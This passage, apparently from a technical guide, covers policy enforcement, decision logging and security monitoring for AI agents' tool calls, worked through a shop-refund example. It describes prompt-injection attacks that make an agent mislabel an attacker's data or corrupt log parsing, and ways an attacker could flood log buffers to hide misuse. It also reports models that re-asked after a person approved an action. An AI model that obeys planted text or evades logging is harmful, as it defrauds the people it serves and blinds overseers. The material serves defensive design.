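The model must choose from a short list of values, such as "trusted" or "untrusted" for the source of an argument. Ordinary software adds facts such as the tool's name to the model's answers. The rules then allow or deny the call, and the same facts always lead to the same decision. Before deployment, a solver checks that no combination of facts lets the rules violate a fixed list of security requirements.

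The solver can't check whether the model extracted the right facts. If a planted email causes the model to label the attacker's account number "trusted", the solver will correctly apply the rules to a false fact. This is harder than attacking an unprotected agent, because the planted text has to produce a particular wrong value as well as mislead the agent. Zhang and colleagues measure successful attacks and completed tasks, which reflect extraction errors only indirectly.

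They used half of the attack cases in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks, to develop the policies. GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds and people reviewed them. The other half of the cases served as the test. These are the results for agents that ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro:

| Test | Policy developed on | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
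|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No policy | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | AgentDojo | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | AgentDyn | 22.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn | No policy | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | AgentDyn | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | AgentDojo | 10.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% |

On the other three models, at most 0.7% of attacks also succeeded when the policy came from the same benchmark. With policies from the other benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the agent could do little of its work. A company that adds new tools would probably have to develop the policy again, and a low attack rate by itself wouldn't show that the new policy was good.

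### Models that know the rules

If a model can read and follow the rules itself, an external decision might seem unnecessary. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested this with 96 cases in which a written policy determined whether the model could act or had to ask first. Three models saw each case with the policy in English, with the policy in a structured form, and with the English policy plus the correct decision. The scores average a model's accuracy on cases where it should act and cases where it should ask:

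| Model | Policy in English | Structured policy | Policy and correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.6% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

None of the models attempted an unauthorized action in any of these conditions, so supplying the decision could improve almost nothing. But these cases contained complete facts and no attacker. The models also received the decision only as information. The simulated tools did not enforce it and would have carried out a forbidden call.

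The models were less cautious when nobody had stated the rules. In another part of the study, ten models judged proposed actions and then carried out the same tasks with tools. Every model asked the user less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of its task attempts. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a model's judgment about an action is a poor guide to how it will act.

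Pochampally also examined what models do after a person answers. In 268 valid trials with a denial, no model took the denied action. Some models didn't always act on an approval. In message-sending tasks with 15 trials per model family, Claude models carried out the approved action in 66.7% of trials and GPT-OSS models in 40.0%, and they asked again in the rest. This favors a design like OBPE's, in which the system sends the held call itself instead of relying on the agent to repeat it.

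### Guidance before and after a refusal

A customer-service agent has to follow rules over a whole conversation, which is harder than deciding one complete case. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) converts a company's policy into a map of required steps, such as identifying the customer and checking eligibility. A second language model, the verifier, tracks the agent's progress and gives it the next required step before each reply to the customer.

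If the agent tries to change a record too early, the software removes the call and the verifier reports what is missing. At the shop, an agent that proposed a refund before looking up the order would get a message that it has to check the date.

This is advice rather than enforcement. After removing one call, the software lets further changes through until the customer's next message, so an agent that repeated the call would succeed. If the verifier breaks down, the agent continues without it. The verifier can also misread the conversation.

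Kang and colleagues tested a GPT 5.4 agent on simulated customer service. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed correctly in all four attempts. PolicyGuard, an earlier system, checks only calls that change a record and returns an explanation when it blocks one.

| Domain | No guidance | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
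| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |
| Average | 41.6% | 46.2% | 61.6% |

The retail gains are not statistically significant. In telecom, the agent must diagnose a fault in a fixed order, often without changing any record, so PolicyGuard rarely intervened. Explaining refusals seems to have helped less there than guiding the agent before it made a mistake. In a separate check of the telecom conversations, 56.2% of attempts with PolicyGuide reached the right result by the required steps, compared with 17.5% without guidance.

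Giving the agent the map without the verifier didn't reliably help. On a smaller set of retail tasks, the share completed in all four attempts fell from 57.5% to 35.0%. The models in DelegationBench had followed written rules almost perfectly, but each case required only one decision, and the text already contained every fact they needed.

Guidance reveals part of the policy to the agent. OBPE avoids this by returning only a general failure. In a test with 20 airline tasks, simulated customers made false claims to get forbidden changes. They succeeded in 8.7% of attempts with PolicyGuide and 20.0% without it, so the extra information didn't seem to help them. The shop could use both guidance to help the agent and a binding check at the refund tool. The verifier costs about $0.40 per conversation, which is acceptable for a $350 refund but expensive for a question about opening hours.

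### Why the results can't be ranked

OBPE, AgentCap and ActGov all sharply reduced unsafe results without relying on the agent to recognize an attack. All three also prevented some legitimate work, especially where a policy didn't fit the tasks. PolicyGuide increased the number of completed tasks, partly because its benchmark counts a correct refusal as a success, whereas OBPE's measure of fulfilled tasks counts it as a failure.

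The studies also define safety differently:

| Study | Safety failure | Source of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| OBPE | Protected data reaches the agent or its answer, or a forbidden change goes through | The authors |
| AgentCap | The attacker's action goes through | The authors, from the benchmarks' tools and tasks |
| ActGov | The attacker reaches their goal | GPT-5.5 and human reviewers, from half of the attack cases |
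| DelegationBench | The model tries to act when it should ask | The author, with no attacker |
| PolicyGuide | A dishonest customer obtains a forbidden change | The benchmark's policy, which GPT 5.4 converted into steps |

An agent that reads a protected note and does nothing with it fails OBPE's test but could pass AgentCap's. The two figures measure different things, so OBPE's 0.2% does not show that it performed worse than AgentCap, which scored 0.0%.

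On the AgentDojo benchmark with no defense, 45.6% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in the AgentCap study, but at most 6.9% succeeded against any of the four models in the ActGov study. A defense could therefore lower the success rate by many more percentage points in the AgentCap study.

Both studies also tested Progent, the system that checks whether a policy change grants new permissions. On AgentDojo tasks without an attack, a GPT-4o agent completed 68.0% with Progent and 78.4% with AgentCap. In the ActGov study, Progent did better than ActGov on DeepSeek-v4-pro (81.6% against 75.5%) but worse on Qwen3.6-flash (65.3% against 71.4%). Because changing the model reversed the order of two systems within one study, comparing percentages across studies won't show which system is best. Finding the best system would take a test with the same models, attacks and tasks for every system, and with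 policies written by people who hadn't seen the test cases.

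## What a decision record contains

A week after request B, the customer who wanted $620 complains, and Dana has to explain the refusal. The refund tool never ran, so its log has no entry for the request. She has to rely on the decision record the policy engine wrote when it evaluated the call, and she can answer the customer only if the shop chose to keep the fields that explain the refusal.

### OPA's decision log

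Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes a format that covers the basics. With the Rego version of the refund policy, the record for request B could look like this:

```json
{
  "labels": { "app": "refund-gateway", "version": "v1.19.0" },
  "decision_id": "b7d2-0002",
  "bundles": { "refunds": { "revision": "9c41e7a" } },
  "path": "refunds/allow",
  "input": { "action": "refund", "amount": 620, "order_age_days": 20 },
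  "result": false,
  "requested_by": "10.0.4.17:59943",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-14T10:05:40Z"
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `labels` | The copy of OPA that made the decision, and its version |
| `decision_id` | A unique identifier, which OPA also returns to the enforcement point |
| `bundles` | The revision of each bundle of rules in use at that moment |
| `path` | The rule whose value the enforcement point requested |
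| `input` | The request as OPA received it |
| `result` | The answer |
| `requested_by` | The client that sent the query, usually a network address |
| `timestamp` | The time of the decision |

Investigators can easily misread `requested_by`, which holds the address of the client that queried OPA. The client here is the gateway, so every agent behind it has the same address in its records. To record the agent's identity, the shop has to include it in the input or configure OPA to copy an HTTP header that contains it.

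The $500 limit doesn't appear in the record either, because it is stored in OPA's data document. Dana would have to open the bundle with revision `9c41e7a` to find it.

The result is `false` for both B and C. OPA can now help separate them without a change to the query. If the policy author attaches an ID to a rule, OPA lists that ID in the record's `ids` field whenever the rule succeeds. If the `too_old` rule had the ID `refund-window`, that ID would appear in C's record but not in B's. Open Policy Agent's *package logs*, which documents version 1.7.1 from July 2025, doesn't include the `ids` field, so older installations can't use this method.

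The list also depends on how much of a rule OPA evaluates. For a $620 refund on a 120-day-old order, the amount check fails first, so OPA never evaluates `too_old`. The record would look like B's, whereas Cedar would report `refund-window` for the same request.

### Fields that agents need

OPA's format suits a web service where one user makes one request. An agent may act for somebody else, receive its task from another agent and make dozens of calls before it finishes. Its records therefore need more fields:

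| Field | Question it answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| User | For whom did the agent act? | The login token |
| Agent | Which program proposed the call? | The login token |
| Delegation chain | Which agents passed the task on? | The token's `act` claims |
| Session | Which other calls belong to the task? | The application |
| Tool | Which operation, on which server? | The tool call |
| Arguments or their digest | What exactly did the agent propose? | The tool call |
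| Determining policies | Which rules produced the decision? | The policy engine |
| Approval | Who agreed to the call, and when? | The approval system |
| Trace identifier | Which entries in other logs concern this call? | The request's headers |

Some products already record part of this. The Janssen Project's Cedarling, a decision point built on Cedar, logs the action, the resource, the decision and selected claims from the caller's tokens. At its debug level, it logs all the entity data Cedar used, because any of it might matter to a forensic investigation. At the shop, that data could include a customer's home address.

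To keep private arguments out of the log, the enforcement point can store only a hash of them, called a digest. An investigator who has the arguments from elsewhere can hash them again and check that the result matches. But someone who knows the order number could recover the amount by trying every value from $0.01 to $499.99, which takes at most 49,999 attempts. A keyed hash prevents this as long as people who read the log can't get the key. The shop also can't replay a decision from a digest alone.

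### The records for A, B and C

Suppose Dana gives a case to the triage agent, which passes it to the refund agent. With the Cedar policies, the record for request A could be:

```json
{
  "decision_id": "d-1001",
  "time": "2026-09-14T10:02:11Z",
  "trace_id": "3e9b1c70d84f4a2f96c05ab7e21d6f48",
  "session": "case-7731",
  "user": "dana",
  "agent": "refund-agent",
  "delegated_by": ["triage-agent"],
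  "tool": "process_refund",
  "arguments": { "orderId": "5521", "amount": 350 },
  "facts": { "order_age_days": 20, "source": "order-db" },
  "policy_revision": "9c41e7a",
  "engine": "cedar 4.11.0",
  "mode": "enforce",
  "decision": "allow",
  "reason": "permit_matched",
  "determining_policies": ["refund-limit"],
  "policy_errors": [],
  "approval": null
}
```

The record stores the order's age separately from the arguments because the age came from the database and the model wrote the arguments. If an investigator later finds the age among the arguments, that alone suggests a refund on an old order was approved because the policy relied on an age the model supplied.

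Request B has the same fields, with these differences:

```json
{
  "decision_id": "d-1002",
  "arguments": { "orderId": "5530", "amount": 620 },
  "policy_revision": "9c41e7a",
  "decision": "deny",
  "reason": "no_permit_matched",
  "determining_policies": [],
  "policy_errors": []
}
```

No policy produced this refusal, so the list of determining policies has to be empty. An empty list could also mean that the engine crashed, the logging software lost the field, or somebody removed it for privacy, but the explicit reason rules these out. The list of errors distinguishes B, where the policy worked as intended, from a request with no amount. That request gets the same refusal plus an error from `refund-limit`, and the shop has to repair the enforcement point.

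The policy revision matters more for B than for the other two requests. Dana can look up the rule that refused C, but B was refused because no rule allowed it, and she can confirm that only by checking the whole policy set in force at the time. If finance adds a permit for loyal customers the next morning, the updated policies would suggest that the engine should have allowed the $620 payment.

For request C, the record names the rule:

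```json
{
  "decision_id": "d-1003",
  "arguments": { "orderId": "4876", "amount": 350 },
  "facts": { "order_age_days": 120, "source": "order-db" },
  "policy_revision": "9c41e7a",
  "decision": "deny",
  "reason": "forbid_matched",
  "determining_policies": ["refund-window"],
  "policy_errors": []
}
```

XACML products can make this distinction in the decision itself. The log described in Axiomatics' *Audit log message format* records XACML's own results, so with equivalent rules B would appear as "Not applicable" and C as "Deny". The log also contains the attribute values the engine fetched during evaluation, such as the order's age.

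If a supervisor approves B later, the shop should write a new record that refers to `d-1002` and leave the original unchanged. The new record's approval field would contain the supervisor's name, the time, and a digest of the approved arguments, so an investigator can check that she agreed to $620 on this order.

### Trace and processing-activity identifiers

One refund leaves entries in several logs: the agent's, the gateway's, the decision point's, the refund tool's and the payment provider's. Clocks differ slightly and agents make calls in parallel, so matching these entries by time is unreliable. Trace Context, a web standard, solves this by giving the whole transaction a random identifier, called the trace ID. Each operation within the transaction, called a span, also has its own identifier.

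In August 2026 the Dutch government introduced two standards for decisions and their records (Digital Government, *PGDI introduces 2 new digital authorisation standards*, 2026). One adapts AuthZEN's request format, and the other defines a decision log. Both include fields that AI agents need, though neither was written specifically for them.

The request format comes from Trimpe (2026), in *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*. It puts the trace identifiers into the context of the request, where the decision point can copy them into its record. In request A, the action and context would become:

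```json
"action": {
  "name": "refund",
  "properties": {
    "processing_activity_id": "https://shop.example/activities/refunds"
  }
},
"context": {
  "amount": 350,
  "time": "2026-09-14T10:02:11Z",
  "traceparent": "00-3e9b1c70d84f4a2f96c05ab7e21d6f48-a17c02d95be3f846-01",
  "tracestate": "shop=refunds"
}
```

The long value in `traceparent` is the trace ID from A's record, and the shorter one after it identifies the caller's span. The `tracestate` field holds extra data for particular tracing products.

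The processing-activity identifier records the purpose of the action. European organizations that handle personal data keep a register of why they do so, and this field links to an entry in it. An agent might read order 5521 to settle a refund or to choose customers for an advertising campaign, and the tool calls could be identical. With the identifier, an auditor can find every decision made for refunds. The enforcement point should supply the identifier, because the model could choose the wrong one.

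Trimpe also defines an `algorithm_id` for systems listed in a public register of algorithms, and advises organizations to keep both identifiers internal. Organizations do pass trace IDs to each other. *Authorization Decision Log*, the decision log standard by Hofman, van der Meer and Trimpe, requires the receiving organization to keep the trace ID unchanged, so the shop and its payment provider could match their records if both followed the standard.

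Hofman and colleagues set two further rules that affect how the shop should log refunds:

- **A refusal is not an error.** The status "Error" means that the decision point couldn't reach a decision. Otherwise, a hundred refusals like B's would look like an outage.
- **One query produces one record.** If the gateway sent A, B and C in a single message, all three answers would share a record, and the shop would have trouble linking each answer to its own refund. They therefore advise against batching unrelated decisions.

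Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money, and Trace Context has a flag for this. The Dutch standard requires the decision point to write its record regardless of the flag's value. The standard has no fields for a session or a delegation chain, but it allows additional attributes under an organization's own prefix.

### AgentCore's logs, metrics and traces

AgentCore spreads this information across several outputs, and AWS's pages describe them inconsistently. One says that CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, records every enforcement decision in "metrics and logs", but the table in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* lists only metrics and spans for policies.

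In Kanno's log-only test in December 2025, the "DENY" appeared only in the traces, which matches the table. The documentation still describes the same arrangement. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* first says that a log-only policy "only writes results to logs", but its instructions send the reader to traces and metrics. AWS made the service generally available after Kanno's test, so the shop should repeat the test on its own gateway.

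Refusals that AgentCore enforces appear in the application log. Kanno reproduces an entry in which the gateway blocked a call "due to no determining policies", and a refusal like B's would appear the same way. The entry has the severity "ERROR", which is contrary to the Dutch rule.

For request B, the shop would have to combine these outputs:

| Output | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
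| Metrics | Counts of decisions | Individual requests |
| Policy span | Decision, reason, determining policies, mode, policy engine | Caller, tool, arguments, policy version |
| Gateway log | Request and response bodies, trace ID | The decision, in log-only mode |
| Target span | The service called, with start and end times | Whether the customer got the money |

The second row describes the span Kanno published, and newer spans may have more fields. According to AWS's *AgentCore generated gateway observability data*, the gateway's log entries and spans share trace and span IDs, so a program can join them. The shop has to turn on both the log and the traces before a request is made, because AgentCore can't supply them for old requests.

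The missing policy version is harder to work around. In the example in AWS's log-only guide, a content filter's threshold is lowered from 0.7 to 0.65 but the policy keeps its ID, so a span that lists this ID as the determining policy doesn't show which threshold applied. The shop could compare the span's time with its deployment history, but AWS notes that changes take a few seconds to apply, so the threshold would still be uncertain for some requests.

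Anyone who searches the spans has to read the mode along with the decision. In Kanno's example, the decision is "DENY" but the mode is "LOG_ONLY", so the refund went out. A search for "DENY" alone would count it as blocked.

AgentCore has added metrics that save some of this work for rules on trial. `LogOnlyMatches` counts the requests that a log-only policy applied to, and `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` counts those where it would have changed the decision. Suppose the shop tests its stricter 90-day rule while the old one stays active. Request C counts as a match but not a flip, because the old rule already refuses it. A refund on an order with no recorded age counts as both.

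AWS treats a long period with no flips as a sign that activating the policy won't block current traffic. But the evaluation of log-only policies can be incomplete, so the shop should also check `LogOnlyEvalIncomplete` before relying on that result.

### Masking and dropping

A refund request may include the customer's email address or part of a card number, and more people can usually read a log than can open the order database. OPA can therefore edit each record before uploading it. The edits are themselves Rego rules, which receive the whole record as input:

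```rego
package system.log

mask contains "/input/customer_email"

mask contains {
    "op": "upsert",
    "path": "/input/card_number",
    "value": "REDACTED"
} if {
    input.input.card_number
}
```

The first rule erases the email address, and the second replaces the card number. OPA adds the path of each erased field to a list called `erased` and the path of each replaced field to a list called `masked`. An investigator can use these lists to distinguish a hidden value from one that the request never contained. Masking applies only to the input, the result and a cache of outside data, so the decision ID and the bundle revision always remain in the record.

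Each treatment costs the investigator something different:

| Treatment | What remains | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the value | The name of the field | The value, and any link between requests from the same customer |
| Replace it with fixed text | The name of the field and the text | The same |
| Replace it with a keyed hash | A code that stays the same for each customer | The value, except to someone with the key |
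| Drop the record | Nothing | Any sign of the request |

A keyed hash is usually the best compromise for customer identifiers, because Dana could still see that eleven refused refunds came from one customer. The Open Policy Agent (OPA) project warns that cryptographic operations in masking rules can slow OPA down, because it runs those rules for every decision.

Erasing a fact that the policy uses can also reverse a replayed decision. If the shop erased the order's age from request C's record and replayed the request under the original Rego rule, the prohibition would not apply without the age, and OPA would allow the refund. An investigator who overlooked the `erased` list might conclude that the engine had malfunctioned.

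Small mistakes in masking rules can go unnoticed. OPA ignores a path that doesn't exist, so a rule that misspells `customer_email` causes no error and leaves every email address in the log. If the card rule above lacked its condition, it would write "REDACTED" into requests that had no card number. The shop should test these rules with sample records, as it tests the refund rules.

Dropping records is more tempting when the log gets large. A `drop` rule can discard every record that matches a condition, and one of Open Policy Agent's examples discards the records of all requests that a policy allowed. That would be a poor choice for refunds, because two $310 refunds on the same order would both pass the rules and the shop would have discarded the records of both. It would make more sense to drop routine product searches and keep every decision that involves money.

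### Reproducing a decision

An auditor may want to run request C again and see whether the engine still refuses it. Hofman and colleagues divide this into two steps: to reconstruct a decision is to recover everything that went into it, and to replay it is to evaluate those inputs again. They define four levels of detail, each including the ones before it:

| Level | What the record adds | What Dana can learn about request C |
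|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request and response | The agent asked for $350, and the engine refused |
| 2 | The exact policies | The rule allowed 90 days at that time |
| 3 | All outside information | The order database gave an age of 120 days |
| 4 | The engine's version and configuration | Which software applied the rule, and with what settings |

The record can refer to a source for any of this data instead of containing a copy, as long as the reference is enough to retrieve the data. A commit hash is enough for policies, and a timestamp is enough for a database that supports queries of its past states. For other services, the decision point's operator can archive each exchange and put its span ID in the record.

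Logius (2026), which manages the standard, gives an example in which a personnel system queries who may approve an employee's holiday. The record lists Carol and Dan as the answer and points to an archived reply from the personnel database, which shows that Alice, another manager, had no signing authority that day. Without the archived reply, nobody could check why Alice was left out.

The shop could store the order's age in the record, as in the examples above, or refer to the database as of 10:02. A single number takes up little space, so copying it seems safer than relying on the database to preserve its history. Records of decisions that use Dogwood's temporal rules also need to account for the earlier calls in the session, because the outcome depends on them too.

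OPA's record covers part of this list. It includes the input and the bundle revision, and its labels can include the engine's version. But it has no field for the data document, so it doesn't show the version of facts that another program writes directly into OPA. If a policy fetches information during evaluation, OPA can store the request and response in the `nd_builtin_cache` field. According to Open Policy Agent, OPA discards this field when the record is too large to upload, so the decisions that relied on the largest outside responses are the most likely to lose it.

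Engine versions matter because a later release may fix a bug or change how a function works. To replay a decision with confidence, Hofman and colleagues call for recording an exact identifier of the engine, such as the hash of its software package, and the settings of every component that supplied rules or facts. They accept that this isn't always feasible and that many uses don't need it. For refunds, the third level plus the engine's version number is probably enough.

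If the gateway reuses an earlier decision for a new call, the policies may have changed in between. Hofman and colleagues discourage reuse, but where it happens they want a separate record for each use, with references to the original policies and information.

A successful replay confirms that the recorded rules and facts lead to the recorded decision, but not that the facts were true. If the gateway accepted a false age of 20 days from the model, the engine will allow the refund at every replay.

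### Proposed, allowed, executed, effective

Logs often use one word, such as "success", for four different facts about a tool call: the agent proposed it, the policy allowed it, the tool executed it, and it had the intended effect. For a refund, the intended effect is that the customer has her money. These facts can come apart:

| Case | Proposed | Allowed | Executed | Customer has the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
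| Request A, normal course | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Request A, but the refund tool is down | yes | yes | no | no |
| Request A, but the customer's card account is closed | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Request B | yes | no | no | no |
| Request B, with the engine in log-only mode | yes | no | yes | yes |

A decision record can prove at most that the agent proposed the call and that the policy allowed it. The record is the same in the first three cases because the engine writes it before the tool runs. In the last case, the decision record alone would suggest that the money never left.

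A decision record can show an "allow" for an action that nobody requested. For example, a website may query the decision point to find out whether to display a refund button, and a gateway may query it to filter its list of tools. The Dutch standard uses separate event names for searches, but a query of this kind in the ordinary format looks like a real request. The enforcement point should therefore mark such queries in the context.

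Evidence of execution has to come from the gateway or the tool. In AgentCore, a target span shows that the gateway called the refund service and when the call ended. The response's log entry may contain a message from the tool, such as "Refund of $350 processed successfully", but this doesn't prove that the refund was paid. A tool that queues the refund might return the same message hours before the payment fails.

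To confirm that a refund was paid, the shop needs the payment provider's settlement report or the customer's confirmation. If the refund tool stores the decision ID next to the payment reference, an accountant can match each payment to the decision that allowed it. The accountant can also find decisions with no payment, which may mean that a customer is still waiting, and payments made without a recorded check.

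## Sending decision records to security monitoring

An accountant who matches refund payments to decisions once a month may find an unchecked payment weeks after the money has gone. A SIEM can make the same comparison every few minutes, provided the decision records reach it. Request C's record takes this route:

1. The policy engine writes the record and puts it in a buffer, a temporary store in memory or on disk.
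2. The engine uploads the buffered records in batches.
3. A converter translates each record into the format that the SIEM uses for all its sources.
4. The SIEM links the record to others with the same trace ID, session or order.
5. A detection rule searches the linked records and alerts an analyst if they match.

### Full buffers and failed uploads

OPA compresses a batch of records and sends it to an HTTP server. If the server doesn't reply with a success code, OPA puts the batch back in the queue and waits longer before trying again, according to Open Policy Agent. The records therefore survive a short outage, but some may arrive twice, because OPA resends a batch if the server stored it but the reply got lost. The SIEM should discard records with repeated decision IDs, because otherwise it may count the same refusal twice.

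An older edition of the Open Policy Agent (OPA) configuration reference gives a default wait of 5 to 10 minutes between uploads. A shop whose agents make 100,000 calls a day produces about 700 records in 10 minutes, and a crash would lose any that OPA held only in memory. An alert could also arrive 10 minutes after the refund it concerns, so the shop should choose a shorter interval for decisions about money.

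During a long outage the buffer keeps growing. In that older edition it has no size limit by default, and if the shop sets one, OPA drops the oldest records first. An attacker who could disable the receiver might then send thousands of harmless queries to push out the records of earlier misuse. OPA also has an optional limit on records per second and drops any above it, so a flood of product searches could cause it to drop the record of a refund made in the same second.

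Enterprise OPA, a commercial version, can instead make whatever produces the records slow down or stop, which is called backpressure. Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration* lists three options, a memory buffer, a disk buffer or no buffer, and the logger applies backpressure when the memory buffer is full. The default buffer holds 500 mebibytes, or about 262,000 records of 2 kilobytes each. It would take 2.6 days to fill at the shop's normal rate, but a runaway program making 1,000 queries a second would fill it in under five minutes.

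| When the buffer is full | Cost to the shop | Opportunity for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest records | Evidence of earlier calls | Flood the log to remove traces |
| Drop new records | Evidence of current calls | Fill the buffer, then act unrecorded |
| Make the sender wait | Agents slow down or stop | Stop all refunds by attacking the log receiver |

The shop will face this choice less often if it writes each refund's record to a local disk before the enforcement point releases the call. If the write fails, the enforcement point refuses the refund. A SIEM outage then doesn't affect customers until the disk is full, which would take 500 days for a 100-gigabyte disk at 200 megabytes a day. Product searches can continue without a record, since a missing search record does less harm than an idle agent.

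A programming mistake can also lose a record before it reaches the buffer. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao reduce this risk in AgentCap by creating the decision and its audit record in the same branch of the code, from the same values. For an allowed call, AgentCap also puts the record's ID into the permission token before signing the token. An investigator can then trace the token to the decision behind it, although the record may still get lost on the way to the SIEM.

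### From AgentCore to a SIEM

According to AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources*, an AgentCore gateway's logs have no destination until the customer chooses one. They can go to CloudWatch, the storage service S3, or Firehose, which streams data to other systems. The customer can also set a sampling percentage for traces. AgentCore records the policy decision in the trace, so the shop should check that every policy span reaches the SIEM, not just a sample.

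Sumo Logic's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes log collection on the SIEM side and recommends using Firehose. The sample gateway entry contains no policy decision, so the SIEM also needs the policy spans.

The sample also stores the tool call as plain text:

```
params={name=LocationTool, arguments={location=seattle}}
```

The values have no quotation marks around them. The model writes the arguments, so a planted instruction could make it write a "location" containing a closing brace and another `name=`. A simple parser might then report the wrong tool. The shop should test its parser with such values, or get the tool's name from a source that keeps each field separate.

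### Request C in OCSF

Firewalls, login services and databases send records to the SIEM in different formats. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives these records common field names, so one search can cover all of them. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* dates version 1.8.0 to 16 March 2026. Version 1.9.0 seems to be the current one, since pkg.go.dev's *OCSF Toolkit* (2026) shows that OCSF's own software was already using a 1.9.0 schema in September.

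The closest class for a tool call is API Activity, number 6003, which OWASP's *extend ocsf* also uses for AI agents. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Request C could become:

```json
{
  "category_uid": 6,
  "class_uid": 6003,
  "activity_id": 99,
  "activity_name": "Refund",
  "type_uid": 600399,
  "time": 1789380485000,
  "severity_id": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "version": "1.9.0",
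    "profiles": ["security_control"],
    "product": { "name": "refund-gateway", "vendor_name": "Shop" },
    "uid": "d-1003",
    "correlation_uid": "5c0e7d2a9b614f38a1d2c47e90fb6a13"
  },
  "actor": {
    "user": { "name": "dana" },
    "app_uid": "refund-agent",
    "session": { "uid": "case-7731" },
    "authorizations": [{
      "decision": "denied",
      "policy": { "uid": "refund-window", "version": "9c41e7a" }
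    }]
  },
  "api": {
    "operation": "process_refund",
    "request": { "uid": "d-1003", "data": { "amount": 350 } }
  },
  "resources": [{ "type": "order", "uid": "4876" }],
  "src_endpoint": { "name": "agent-host-2" },
  "action_id": 2,
  "disposition_id": 26,
  "unmapped": {
    "delegated_by": ["triage-agent"],
    "order_age_days": 120,
    "age_source": "order-db",
    "reason": "forbid_matched"
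  }
}
```

An `action_id` of 2 means "Denied". A `disposition_id` of 26 means that an authorization check failed, and Tenzir's *security control* lists a separate value, 27, for an error during processing. The converter can therefore distinguish refusals from policy engine failures. In a republished version of the schema, lmodel's *Class* describes a policy object that can hold the rule's ID and version. AgentCore's policy spans didn't fully provide these details in Kanno's test.

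Other parts of the record fit less well:

| In the decision record | Problem in OCSF | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
| A refund as the operation | The class offers create, read, update, delete or other | Use 99 (other) and name it "Refund" |
| The AI agent | OCSF's `agent` object means a security sensor | Use the actor's application ID |
| The triage agent that passed on the case | No obvious field for a chain of agents | Put it in `unmapped` |
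| The order's age and its source | No obvious field | Put both in `unmapped` |
| Request B's missing permit | There is no policy to name | Keep the explicit reason |

The shop should avoid two features of OWASP's example. It puts the agent in the user field, which leaves no place for Dana. It also labels the activity "Agent Tool Use" but gives it the number 1, which means "Create" in Query's *API Activity*. A report that counted newly created objects would include every tool call.

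In log-only mode, the gateway may let through a refund that the new 90-day rule would have refused. The converter should then set `action_id` to 1 ("Allowed") and put the rule's result under `authorizations`. Elastic's *Amazon Security Lake* lists separate fields for the action taken and the authorization result.

Two products can use the same class and still record a refusal differently. In an example from MongoDB, the record of a refused database command has code 13 and "Unauthorized" in the API response, but it has no `action_id` and its actor is empty. A SIEM rule that matches only `action_id` 2 would miss this refusal.

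OCSF version 1.8.0 added a profile for AI operations, which covers the model and its token usage but not the outcome of a policy. Microsoft has a separate schema for agent events in its SIEM, Sentinel. Version 0.1.0 of that schema has fields for the user, the tool, the session and both agents in a handover, which makes it a better fit for the triage agent than OCSF. But it has no dedicated field for a policy decision or the rule behind it, so the shop would have to record these in the general field for additional data.

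### OpenTelemetry's fields for agents

Developers often have traces from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. Its conventions for generative AI describe a tool call as an `execute_tool` operation and name attributes for the agent and the tool. These are the counterparts of the fields in request C's record:

| Decision record | OCSF | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `api.operation` | `gen_ai.tool.name` |
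| Agent | `actor.app_uid` | `gen_ai.agent.id` |
| Session | `actor.session.uid` | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Trace ID | `metadata.correlation_uid` | The span's trace ID |
| Decision | `action_id` | The shop's own attribute |
| Determining policy | `actor.authorizations` | The shop's own attribute |

The shop could name its own attributes `shop.policy.decision` and `shop.policy.id`. OpenTelemetry's conventions were still in development when they were published, so the shop should note which version it uses. AgentCore also has its own way of passing on the session. For agents that run outside it, AWS has the developer set `session.id` in OpenTelemetry's baggage, a set of values that travels with a request.

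These spans can't replace the decision records because the agent's own software usually produces them, and a compromised agent might be able to omit or alter some. According to AWS, OCSF's developers have begun working with OpenTelemetry's to bring the two formats closer together.

### 200 megabytes a day

Suppose the shop's agents handle 10,000 tasks a day and make 10 tool calls for each:

10,000 × 10 = 100,000 records

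100,000 × 2 kilobytes = 200 megabytes

This comes to about 6 gigabytes a month and 73 gigabytes a year before compression, at an average of just over one record a second. The estimate depends mostly on what each record contains. If the shop logged every tool's full response and the average record grew to 50 kilobytes, it would store 5 gigabytes a day. An agent stuck in a loop making one call a second would add 86,400 records in a day, almost doubling that day's total.

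An attacker who controls an agent will mostly use permissions the agent already has, so sampling allowed calls can hide an attack. To save money, a team might send the SIEM every refusal, since refusals look more suspicious, but only 10% of allowed calls. If the agent pays out two $310 refunds on one order and the logging software samples each call independently, the SIEM receives both records only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

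Sampling whole sessions helps a little. The SIEM receives the records of both refunds 10% of the time if they happened in one session, but only 1% of the time if they happened in two. Sampling also makes it impossible to look for payments without a decision record, because 90% of legitimate payments wouldn't have one.

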